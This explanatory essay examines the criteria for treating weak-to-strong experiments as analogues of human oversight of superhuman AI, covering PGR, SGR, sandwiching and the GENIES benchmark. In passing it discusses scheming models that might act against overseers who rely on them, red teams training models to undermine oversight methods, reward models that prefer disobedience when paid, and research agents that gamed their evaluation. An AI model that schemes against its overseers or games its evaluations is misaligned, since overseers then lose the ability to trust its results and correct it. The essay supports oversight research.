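# Criteria for when a weak-to-strong experiment is a valid analogue of superhuman oversight

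## Weak-to-strong experiments and the problem they stand for

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a less capable model supervises a more capable one. Researchers use these experiments as a stand-in for superhuman oversight, in which people train or check an AI whose outputs they cannot reliably evaluate. The weaker model represents the human, and the stronger one represents the superhuman AI. The design comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it a "workhorse" for the study of imperfect supervision. How much an experiment reveals about superhuman oversight depends on how closely its pair of models resembles the future pair of human and AI.

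### Why human feedback may stop working

Developers have steered language models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns something close to what people want if they can tell a good response from a bad one, but otherwise it learns what looks good to them.

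In a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns, the paper's first author, gave the example of an assistant that writes a short piece of code to multiply its input by two. A person can read the code, see that an input of two gives four, and decide whether the assistant did the right thing. The paper, by contrast, gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody can say with confidence whether that code does what the user intended, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

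RLHF could go wrong here in at least two ways. Developers could collect feedback only on the simple programs that people can still judge, but then, as Burns and colleagues point out, it is unclear how the model will behave on complicated ones. Or people could keep rating complicated programs and get many of them wrong, and the model might learn to predict what a human rater would say, errors included, and give that instead of its own best answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) starts from the premise that models already sometimes surpass people on complex tasks, and that human supervision can't be assumed reliable when they do.

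This is all hard to study in advance. When Burns gave the talk, in the week the paper came out, there were no broadly superhuman models to experiment on. Burns added that even with such a model, researchers would not know how to measure whether it was aligned, meaning that it did what people want. Measuring this requires someone who can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the problem arises because nobody can. Better models give researchers something to experiment on, but they also make alignment harder to measure. Burns and colleagues think that a single failure with a superintelligent system could be catastrophic, so researchers cannot simply wait.

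They get around this with an analogue, an experiment that researchers can run today to learn about a situation they cannot yet test. They count a setup as analogous if its results do not rely on assumptions that will break down later, so that today's findings are likely to resemble future ones. Supervising a large model with a small one preserves one feature of the future problem (the supervisor is less capable than the student), while researchers still have correct answers to score against. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) goes further and treats the setup as a framework for verifying alignment techniques, which is a demanding use of an analogy.

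### The setup of Burns and colleagues

Most of the paper's experiments use language tasks with two possible answers. One of the 22 datasets, SciQ, consists of science questions. The researchers paired each question with candidate answers, and the model has to say whether the answer in each pair is correct.

1. The researchers split the examples in half. They take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on the first half with correct labels. This model is the supervisor.
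2. The supervisor labels the second half. It makes mistakes, and its labels are probabilities: it might put the chance that an answer is correct at 70%.
3. The researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. They keep the correct labels out of its training.
4. They fine-tune the same larger model separately on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when its training signal is sound.
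5. They test the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on fresh examples and compare the scores. The correct labels that serve for this scoring are the ground truth.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, so they predicted text and had no particular tendency to do the task. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

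The student might copy its supervisor, mistakes included, because its training rewards agreement with the supervisor. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, it would do exactly that. But a large pretrained model may already be able to answer science questions correctly, and may need the labels only to identify that as the task. Burns and colleagues hoped for this kind of elicitation, in which training gets a model to use an ability it already has. A weak supervisor is poorly placed to teach a new ability. When a student outperforms its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

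### Performance gap recovered

To put a number on the outcome, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test examples right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 85%, a student at 87.5% and a ceiling at 90% also give 0.5, though the student improves on its supervisor by only 2.5 points.

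With plain fine-tuning on the language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (a much weaker model from 2019) typically recovered about half the gap. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size. Median PGR was lower, at about 25%, when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student.

An added loss term changed that last figure dramatically. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and in plain fine-tuning it measures how far the student's predictions lie from the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues mixed the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction, rounded to a firm yes or no:

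$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's rounded prediction}$$

The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives an answer a 40% chance of being correct and the student confidently predicts that it is correct, the target at full weight is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.85, so the student can keep its answer despite the supervisor's label. With this term, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

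The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and it lowered performance on some datasets. The language results also did not carry over to predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses, where plain fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

These numbers are now out of date. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the same kind of problem, again with two-answer tasks. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23, whereas the agents reached 0.97 in five days. But when the team tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. So a PGR close to 1 is attainable, at least on one benchmark, but a method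 with a high PGR may bring very little improvement outside the benchmark.

### Sandwiching

An older design, known as sandwiching, keeps real people in the supervising role. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) took up this proposal, which was then untested, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The model's ability at a task lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable performance out of the model by whatever means they like, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts score the result at the end. In the paper's medical example, a language model has absorbed a great deal of medical research, along with debunked research and social media posts. People with no medical training try to get it to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician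 or opening a textbook. They are in much the same position as everyone would be with a superhuman model, except that experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. On exam questions and on questions about a long story under a five-minute limit, people using the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers excluded one participant from each group of five because that person had outscored the model unaided, which shows that whether a model is "sandwiched" depends on who is using it.

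A weak-to-strong experiment resembles sandwiching, with a small model in place of the non-experts and correct labels in place of the experts. This makes it fast and cheap to run, but the small model's mistakes may look nothing like a person's. The aims also differ somewhat, since much sandwiching work tries to help the non-experts judge better, while Burns and colleagues leave the supervision weak and rely on the student to generalize beyond it.

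### Fixed labels and open-ended outputs

In every language task in Burns and colleagues' paper, the model chooses a label from a short list that the researchers fixed beforehand. The supervisor provides one number per example, an error is a wrong choice, and scoring means counting the correct choices. Open-ended outputs, such as stories, summaries, programs or images, have no such list, and many different outputs can be good, to different degrees and for different reasons. A supervisor might write a complete example for the student to copy, rank two of the student's attempts, or influence the student's choice of words while it writes, and these are very different signals. Scoring the outputs requires a judge, which can be a person, a model or a program, and the judge's mistakes carry over into any PGR computed from its grades.

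The distinction is whether a known correct answer exists to compare the output with, which is not quite the same as whether the model classifies or generates. In Burns and colleagues' chess task, the student writes out a move, but each puzzle has one best move, so the task can be scored like one with fixed labels.

A method that works on one kind of task may not work on the other. The added loss term sets the threshold for a firm yes so that exactly half of each batch of examples passes, which makes sense because the researchers had balanced the two answers in advance. Burns and colleagues say this balancing is practical only in classification with few classes. Balancing has no obvious equivalent for short stories.

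Fixed labels still matter for superhuman oversight. Someone who receives a million lines of code from an AI will want to know whether the code contains a backdoor, which is a yes-or-no question. Burns and colleagues have this kind of question in mind when they discuss eliciting what a model knows about safety, honesty or code security. If a model answered such questions reliably, developers might use it to train other models. But an experiment with fixed labels tests only whether weak supervision can elicit good judgments, not whether it can elicit good programs. Burns and colleagues list complicated generative tasks as future work.

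Many later papers do deal with generation and carry the label "weak-to-strong", but a good number of them use it for a different procedure, so the label is weak evidence that an experiment bears on oversight. In *Allspark*, for example, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to take turns with a partner in writing out the reasoning for a problem, and reward it when the partner's final answer is correct. They then replace the partner with a much larger model, whose weights stay frozen. On a set of abstract puzzles, the larger model's best accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.6%. The aim was to save compute by not running large models during training. The small model learned from correct answers throughout, so it never stood in for a human who lacks them. Liang and colleagues themselves separate methods that train a strong student on weak supervision from methods that guide a frozen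 one. Weak-to-strong search is a method of the second kind. It steers a large model by the difference between the likelihoods that a tuned and an untuned small model assign to a text.

No organization has issued an agreed list of criteria for deciding whether a weak-to-strong experiment is a valid analogue of superhuman oversight. Two of the checks below, on pretraining leakage and on the supervisor's errors, come from weaknesses that Burns and colleagues identified in their own setup.

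1. What do the experimenters claim that the result shows about superhuman oversight?
2. Does the student outperform its supervisor?
3. Does the student's information about the task come from the supervisor or from somewhere else?
4. Had the student already seen, in its pretraining data, performance at the level the experiment tries to elicit?
5. Do the supervisor's errors resemble those that people would make?
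6. Could the supervisor have judged the student's outputs reliably after all?

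## Stating what the experiment is supposed to show

A weak-to-strong result is valid or invalid only as support for a particular conclusion. The same result can be good evidence that large models sometimes outdo their teachers but poor evidence that people could safely train a superhuman AI. Whoever runs or reads the experiment should therefore write down the conclusion, and each assumption that connects it to the measurements, before looking at any scores.

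Some writers on AI benchmarks already work this way, following Michael Kane's account of validity in testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes five inferences that someone might draw from a benchmark score. More theoretical inferences have to meet more conditions and need more evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies joining one such claim to the next. In weak-to-strong work, the poorly supported step is from the claim that a method gets good answers out of GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor to the claim that people will stand to a superhuman model roughly as GPT-2 stands to GPT-4. A high score supports only the first claim.

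### Three claims

An experimenter might be making any of these claims:

1. A student can outperform its supervisor.
2. A particular method works, meaning that it improves on plain fine-tuning.
3. The method will still work when humans supervise superhuman models.

The first claim needs only some clean cases, whether or not the supervisor resembles a person. Burns and colleagues provided far more than that, since their students outperformed their supervisors at almost every combination of student and supervisor sizes.

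The second needs a comparison on tasks that the researchers did not use to develop the method. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and on 8 of their 22 language datasets, and kept GPT-4 and the other datasets for testing. Even then, a method may work in only one setting. Bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still, clearly helped on their chess puzzles. In preliminary tests it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, so their results support only the claim that bootstrapping works on chess. More recently, Wen and colleagues found a similar problem when their agents achieved high benchmark scores but almost no gain on a production-scale model.

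The third claim rests on assumptions that the experiment does not test. Burns and colleagues list several of their own, which they do not treat as true by default. They assume that a pretrained model will be highly capable without having long-term goals, and so will not try to deceive anyone. They assume that some concept people care about, such as honesty, comes naturally enough to the model for training to elicit it. They also assume that somewhat superhuman models will exist long enough to help with the rest of the problem.

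Ansh's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* would split the third claim in two, depending on whether the strong model is scheming against its overseers. If it is not, researchers can test a method by withholding the correct answers and measuring how well the trained model does. If it is, they need a harsher test, in which a red team trains copies of the strong model to undermine the method and the method's designers must make it work anyway. Ansh doubts that anyone yet knows how to become confident that weak-to-strong techniques will work on a scheming model. An ordinary weak-to-strong experiment therefore supports, at best, the version of the claim that assumes no scheming.

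### A problem to study or a technique to use

People use "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean either a small-scale model of the oversight problem or a technique for solving it. Burns and colleagues use it in both senses. They present their setup as an analogy, and in an appendix they list weak-to-strong techniques alongside RLHF as ways to align a future model.

If the experiment is a model of the problem, researchers may test any method in it, including scalable oversight, which tries to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having an AI point out flaws in the outputs under review. Ansh argues that researchers should compare scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training on equal terms and mix them freely. For example, a person might compare two responses with the help of an AI's critiques and state a level of confidence, and the student might then train only on the confident comparisons.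 On this reading, the experiment must contain the difficulties that people will face, but no method has to succeed, because researchers learn something about how hard the problem is even if every method fails.

If the experiment tests a technique, the experimenter has to specify what the humans will provide and what the training will do with it, not just hope that a capable model will generalize well from flawed labels. The technique also has to beat simpler alternatives. If the experimenter assumes that the strong model is not deceptive, one alternative is to ask it directly, without using weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks for their largest models. When the labels came from a weak supervisor, fine-tuning with their added loss term generally did better than prompting.

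*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on how the technique fits into OpenAI's alignment plans, gives the example of training a model to tell the truth on questions that people can answer, imperfectly, and relying on it to extend the concept to questions that they cannot. The post calls this a "leap of faith on generalization" and suggests using the technique mainly as a check on models trained in other ways, or alongside other checks. A superhuman model would probably understand when people were relying on it in this way, and that would be a natural time for it to act against them. An experiment in which every test question has a known answer does not reproduce this situation.

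### Testbeds

Engineers test rocket parts on the ground, in chambers that reproduce the pressure of space or on rigs that shake them. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same approach for AI. Nobody can grade a model's behaviour on tasks beyond human judgment, but researchers can test their tools for controlling generalization on easier problems with a similar structure. If developers can control how a model generalizes from school mathematics to university mathematics, they are more likely to be able to control how it generalizes from there to problems that nobody can check.

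A testbed has to share the structure that makes the real problem hard and vary everything else. A tool that generalizes from easy to hard mathematics may depend on something specific to mathematics, so the experimenter should also try code, history and logic puzzles. A testbed should also be hard to game. In TrojAI, a benchmark for finding hidden triggers planted in a model, a program can score well by searching for simple patterns, because most of the triggers are simple. Wen and colleagues' agents also gamed their evaluation in ways the researchers had not expected. Anthropic, where the work took place, now sees designing evaluations, more than coming up with ideas, as the main bottleneck in this research.

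An experiment may not share the relevant structure with the task it stands in for, even when the two look nearly the same. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described training a model to criticize code in which people had deliberately planted bugs. Since the researchers knew where the bugs were, they could grade the critic, and it missed fewer of them than ChatGPT did. They then asked people to judge whether solutions written by a model were right, with and without the critic. People with the critic did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been noise. The critic's success at finding planted bugs therefore didn't clearly carry over to helping people judge naturally occurring ones.

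To build GENIES, Clymer and colleagues first created 69 distribution shifts. In each one, a model trains on one kind of instruction and is tested on another. The models are reward models, which judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. Six categories contain what Clymer and colleagues call extreme shifts, such as from Python programming to American history, or from code with several bugs to better code. Two more categories probe for particular failures. In one probe, the instruction mentions a $100 reward for disobeying it.

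To separate a failure of training from a lack of ability, they divide the model's accuracy on the new task (S) by the accuracy it reaches after training on that task (T). A second measure first subtracts the accuracy (Z) of a simple rule, which always prefers the response that the pretrained model finds more predictable:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

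If S is 80%, Z is 60% and T is 100%, elicitation is 80%, but training added only 20 points to what the rule already gave.

LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, generalized well across the extreme shifts. For example, after training on programming problems, it reached 87% elicitation on American history. The probes showed that it had not learned to judge whether a response follows instructions. The researchers might have concluded that it had if they had tested only the extreme shifts. Reward models often preferred the disobedient response when the instruction offered $100 for it, and they favoured accurate answers even when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Across all the shifts, LLaMA-30B agreed with the predictability rule on 70% of examples and with the correct answers on only 66%.

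Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 of the 69 shifts for the GENIES benchmark, choosing ones on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. The best of seven methods, which worked from the model's internal activations, reached an average differential elicitation of 12%. Using all of the model's measured ability would have given a score of about 48%. On 6 of the 15 shifts, the best method was close to chance or worse. Because they chose the 15 for their difficulty, these figures do not show how often fine-tuning fails in general.

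One important difference between GENIES and a weak-to-strong experiment is that the training labels in GENIES are correct. The developers lack labels only for the new task, so GENIES represents a setting where people give feedback only on what they can judge. It also doesn't include superhuman tasks. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgment, and that a technique that succeeds on them may not transfer to tasks beyond human ability.

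Ansh adds that the problems people can grade are not always easier than the ones they cannot. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as alignment research, but people have spent more effort learning to check such protocols. A testbed in a field like this could use the model that developers intend to deploy, which would remove the need to extrapolate from smaller models. However, a scheming model could still recognize the field and behave well there.

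### Right goals, too little understanding

One objection to the whole analogy is that the experiment may count a good outcome as failure. If the student simply adopts its supervisor's preferences, PGR is zero. But a superhuman AI that adopted human preferences, rather than replacing them with its own idea of the correct ones, might seem like good news. Departing from the supervisor is desirable only where the supervisor has misunderstood the situation. The supervisor standing in for humanity should therefore have the right goals but too little understanding.

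The objection continues that people in that position would not behave like the small model. Suppose an AI offers two plans for a chemical plant that are both far beyond anyone's comprehension. People know they want a plant that works and hurts nobody, but they have no idea which plan provides it, so they could only guess. Nobody would keep training an AI on labels they knew were nearly random. They would tell it in words what they want and rely on its ability to follow instructions.

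One reply is that the supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments do, in a sense, have the right goals, because each was trained on correct labels for the intended task and its remaining errors come mostly from lack of ability. This is convincing for science questions but less so for human preferences between chatbot responses. A small model trained on such preferences may misjudge a response because it fails to understand it or because it has learned a different standard, such as favoring long answers, and the experiment does not separate these two kinds of error.

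Labels can also fall somewhere between reliable and random. People might be right seven times in ten without knowing which seven, and they could easily keep collecting such labels. They could also label only the cases where they feel confident, as Ansh suggests. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this by keeping the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when only about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were. In a related test, they fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles alone. The models improved on average, but did no better on hard puzzles than before the training.

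Telling the AI what to do does not avoid the problem either. The AI would have learned to follow instructions on tasks that people can grade, and people would be relying on it to do the same on tasks they cannot grade. GENIES tests this kind of generalization, and LLaMA-30B often failed. LLaMA-30B is weak by 2026 standards, and newer models may not make the same mistakes, but people would still have no direct way to check whether an AI was following instructions on tasks they cannot grade.

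The objection is strongest against asking people which plans they prefer when they cannot understand the plans. It is much weaker against the yes-or-no questions that Burns and colleagues hope to use and that Leike takes as the central case. Leike's examples include whether a statement is true and whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. People know what harm is but may still miss it in a record they cannot follow. An experimenter who claims relevance to superhuman oversight should say which of these situations the supervisor represents.

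Artificial sandwiching, a variant of sandwiching that Samuel Bowman described in 2022, replaces the non-expert with a small model. This raises a further requirement, because a small model can do well in such a test without conveying any goal. If it answers multiple-choice questions after reading a debate between large models, its answers may improve even though the large models never had to infer a goal from it. By contrast, when people ask a capable assistant to write something, the main task is often conveying what they have in mind.

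An experiment could include this difficulty by giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt, having it interact with the large model, and testing whether the large model, slightly modified by the end, pursues that goal. The large model has to learn the goal through the small model's supervision, because if it could have guessed the goal from the task alone, it is unclear how much the supervision contributed to the result.

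### When failure is more informative than success

No experiment will match superhuman oversight exactly. Some differences make the experiment easier than the real thing and others make it harder, and for many of them we can tell which. Burns and colleagues identify two that probably make it easier. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that people may have to supervise on data that are unfamiliar as well as complex, which weakens their supervision further.

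| Difference from superhuman oversight | Effect on the experiment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The student has had little practice at imitating small models, whereas future models will probably predict people very well | Easier | Burns and colleagues |
| The student may have met the task during pretraining | Easier | Burns and colleagues |
| The supervisor labels data much like the data it learned from | Easier | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* |
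| The student is not trying to undermine its training | Easier | Ansh |
| The supervisor is too weak to make use of an AI assistant | Harder | Ansh |
| The widest gap in pretraining compute is about ten-million-fold, against a target of about ten-thousand-fold for OpenAI's plan | Harder | *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* |

Failure is more informative than success when the experiment is easier overall than overseeing a superhuman model. A method that fails under favourable conditions will probably fail under worse ones, but a method that succeeds may have needed the favourable conditions. Suppose that 30% of proposed methods would work on superhuman models, and that 95% of those pass the experiment, as do half of the rest. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 30% to about 45%, and a failure lowers it to about 4%.

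Reward modelling is a good test case because it is the step of RLHF where human judgments enter. Burns and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on comparisons of ChatGPT responses and usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, almost never more than 20%. They concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Leike, a co-author, later called the result "some amount of evidence" for that view, but cautioned that humans differ from small models and that the argument rests on analogy.

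The compute gap between supervisor and student could have made the experiment unfairly hard, but PGR stayed low even when the two were fairly close in size, so the gap does not explain the result. Training for too long explains only a little of it. With large gaps, students often improved at first and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors, but stopping each student at its best point typically added only about 5 percentage points. Finding that point also required the correct labels, which the method is not supposed to use. The low PGR therefore counts against plain fine-tuning on unaided human judgments.

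A method's failure is evidence against that method and its close relatives, but not against every method. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, before giving it the supervisor's labels. Together with the cheating choice of stopping point, this brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. Wen and colleagues' agents later closed nearly the whole gap on a different chat dataset, though with small models. The student had about 4 billion parameters and the supervisor about half a billion, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The 2023 result therefore did not prove that weak supervision cannot elicit good judgments of chat responses.

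The asymmetry no longer holds when the outcome depends on a difference that makes the experiment harder. Ansh notes that a supervisor at GPT-2's level is far too weak to take part in scalable oversight, whereas a person can read a critique, ask for an explanation or refuse to answer. A method that fails because its supervisor could do none of these things might still work with human supervisors.

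It can also fail if a method works better on larger students. PGR rose with student size on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, so a method that failed on a small student might have succeeded on a large one, though on chess PGR fell as students grew. Across Clymer and colleagues' 69 shifts, smaller models largely did well on the same shifts as LLaMA-30B, with correlations from 0.74 for a model a tenth of its size to 0.95 for one nearly half its size. That is reassuring, but only over a tenfold range of model sizes.

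Nobody yet knows in which direction some differences between the experiment and superhuman oversight bias the result. For example, superhuman models may be trained in a way that makes them generalize differently from today's models, which could make weak supervision more or less effective. Burns and colleagues recommend varying the setup to see whether a result holds. A method's failure is more likely to carry over to superhuman models if it occurs with students trained in several quite different ways than if it occurs with a single family of models.

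## Checking that the student outperforms its supervisor

If a student scores no higher than its supervisor, the experiment has not shown that weak supervision can get more out of a model than the supervisor could provide itself. Such a student has usually learned to imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues produced this outcome on purpose. They added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct", and then asked the student what it thought, so the student could fit its training labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

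A student can match its supervisor's score without imitating it. Two models that each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on every question if one copies the other, but on only 58% if their mistakes are unrelated, so the rate of agreement is worth checking along with the scores. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement above that level means they share some errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy under plain fine-tuning, so their students had copied some of their supervisors' mistakes even though they outperformed them overall.

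An experiment must at least show that the student outperforms its supervisor. This is not enough, because the student is the more capable model and may have been better than its supervisor before training.

### The four numbers

To tell what the supervision did, a reader needs four scores from the same test:

1. the supervisor
2. the starting student, before it receives any weak supervision
3. the student after weak supervision
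4. the ceiling, which is the same student trained on correct labels

PGR uses three of these scores and omits the student's score before weak-to-strong training. Later papers that use the formula have tended to omit it too. For instance, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure as three steps that each produce one model and one score, and none of them measures the student before this training.

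Suppose the supervisor scores 40, the student scores 60 before supervision and 62 after, and the ceiling is 70. PGR is (62 − 40)/(70 − 40) = 22/30, or 0.73. Without any supervision, it would already have been 20/30, or 0.67. Supervision closed 2 of the 10 points between the student's starting score and the ceiling, so the high PGR overstates its effect.

The correction is to measure progress from where the student started. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this in a related experiment, where they trained models on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones. Their measure, supervision gap recovered (SGR), takes the untrained strong model as its baseline. They chose it because an untrained strong model can greatly outperform a trained weaker one, which is what they observed. Carried over to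 weak supervision, it becomes

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{student after supervision} - \text{starting student}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{starting student}}$$

In the example, SGR is 2/10, or 0.2. The two measures are connected. If *u* is the PGR that an untouched student would get, then

$$\text{PGR} = u + (1 - u)\cdot\text{SGR}$$

which here gives 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.73. When *u* is large, almost any method will have a respectable PGR, including one that does nothing.

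Some results hold up after this correction. Hase and colleagues usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap after removing the student's head start. When they trained on third-grade science questions and tested on college ones, a much wider jump, one method still recovered 57%. Because their labels were correct, these results show that a little training can elicit a lot from a strong model, but not that a weak supervisor's labels can.

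SGR can't simply replace PGR, because it has the opposite flaw. A student that starts out worse than its supervisor can reach the supervisor's level by copying it and still have a positive SGR. The table shows four invented cases.

| Case | Supervisor | Starting student | After supervision | Ceiling | PGR | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from a high start | 40 | 60 | 62 | 70 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
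| Supervision does harm | 40 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Copying from a low start | 60 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Student passes both | 70 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Only the first and last students end with scores above both their supervisor's and their own starting score. The scores of 60, 70 and 75 in the last row come from an illustration in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), in which a 70% teacher brings a 60% student to 75%. The paper explores the explanation that the two models have different knowledge. This is the clearest form of the result, since neither model could have reached 75% alone.

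In the standard setup, researchers use correct labels to train the supervisor. A stricter test is whether training the strong model directly on correct labels would work better. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the weakly supervised student with the same strong model trained directly on a limited set of labelled examples. If the directly trained model makes smaller errors, the weak supervisor was unnecessary. This matters when choosing a training method, but less for oversight, where the supervisor represents human judgment and nobody has better labels to give the student.

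### When supervision makes the student worse

In the table's second row, training lowers the student's score from 60 to 55, which is still 15 points above its supervisor's. PGR is 0.5, so a paper that reports only PGR would present this drop as recovering half the gap.

Because fine-tuning rewards agreement with the supervisor, it pushes the student towards wrong answers on questions that the student had right and the supervisor had wrong. A student that starts well ahead of its supervisor has many such questions, so its score can fall a long way. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a Qwen student's score on an instruction-following test fell from 32.3 to 17.8 after plain fine-tuning on its supervisor's outputs, though it still beat the supervisor's 13.8.

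Burns and colleagues saw the same thing on chess puzzles. Their models' pretraining data included chess games, and the models could already solve some puzzles when given only the moves so far. Larger models solved more. But after training by the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of student size, so some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than models of the same size without this training.

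An experiment should compare the student with its own performance before training, even though the starting student may not be a real alternative in superhuman oversight. People could not grade the untouched model, so they would not know it was doing well, and they might want to train it anyway to make sure it was attempting the right task. In that case, what matters is arguably whether training on flawed labels lowers the model's performance to human level, which PGR does help measure. But a developer would still want to know that training had removed a quarter of the model's lead over its human supervisors. And if the claim is that weak supervision elicited an ability, the student has to show more of that ability after training than before.

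### Why some students start low and others high

The starting score depends heavily on the kind of model. A base model has only been pretrained, so given a science question and a candidate answer, it may write another question instead of judging the answer, even if it could tell that the answer was wrong. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow prompts, so it attempts the task straight away.

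Burns and colleagues looked at how much this matters at different sizes. On seven of their language tasks, they compared three ways of getting answers from base models:

- zero-shot prompting, where the prompt describes the task but gives no solved examples
- 5-shot prompting, which adds five solved examples
- fine-tuning

For the science questions, the prompt told the model to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. All the labels in this comparison were correct. Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but far better at the largest, where 5-shot prompting rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. A small base model therefore needs training to show what it can do, while a very large one may need only a description of the task and a few examples.

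Burns and colleagues then had the weak supervisor label the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and rose with better supervisors, so the labels did make a difference. For the largest students, five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as, or better than, plain fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels. This makes these students' high PGR on language tasks less impressive than it looks, since part of it may reflect how easily a large model picks up a familiar task, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge.

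A low starting score can also result from a poor prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that the base model Llama2-70b did notably badly on two sets of mathematics problems before any weak supervision. The paper takes this as a sign that the model's abilities had not yet come out, which is plausible, but a better prompt might have brought some of them out without that supervision. The fair starting score is the best one that researchers can get without labels for the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes close to this standard by testing its base models with a heavily optimized prompt that makes them behave like assistants, which raises their scores significantly. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of prompt for one of their baselines.

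*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also rightly lists chat models as a separate baseline. The Llama 2 chat models had already learned from nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and about 3 million human preference judgments. Their high starting performance is a product of that human supervision, so an experimenter who uses one as the student has less capability left to elicit and must also separate the effect of the earlier supervision from that of the experiment.

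Another worry with a base model is that the supervisor's labels taught it only the format of the task, such as answering with a 1 or a 0. Hase and colleagues checked for this in their experiments by prompting models with trivially simple questions in the right format. They found that performance on hard questions depended on the difficulty of the examples, not just their format. The same control would work in a weak-to-strong experiment. If trivial examples improve the student's performance as much as the supervisor's labels do, the labels conveyed little beyond the format.

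### Faults in the measurement

Even with all four numbers, the ratio can mislead, most often because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Dividing by a small gap magnifies every error in the student's score. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 77.5%, plus or minus 0.9 points, and a corresponding PGR of 0.42, plus or minus 0.04. These figures imply a gap of about 21 points. With a gap of 5 points, the same error in accuracy would have produced an error of 0.18 in PGR.

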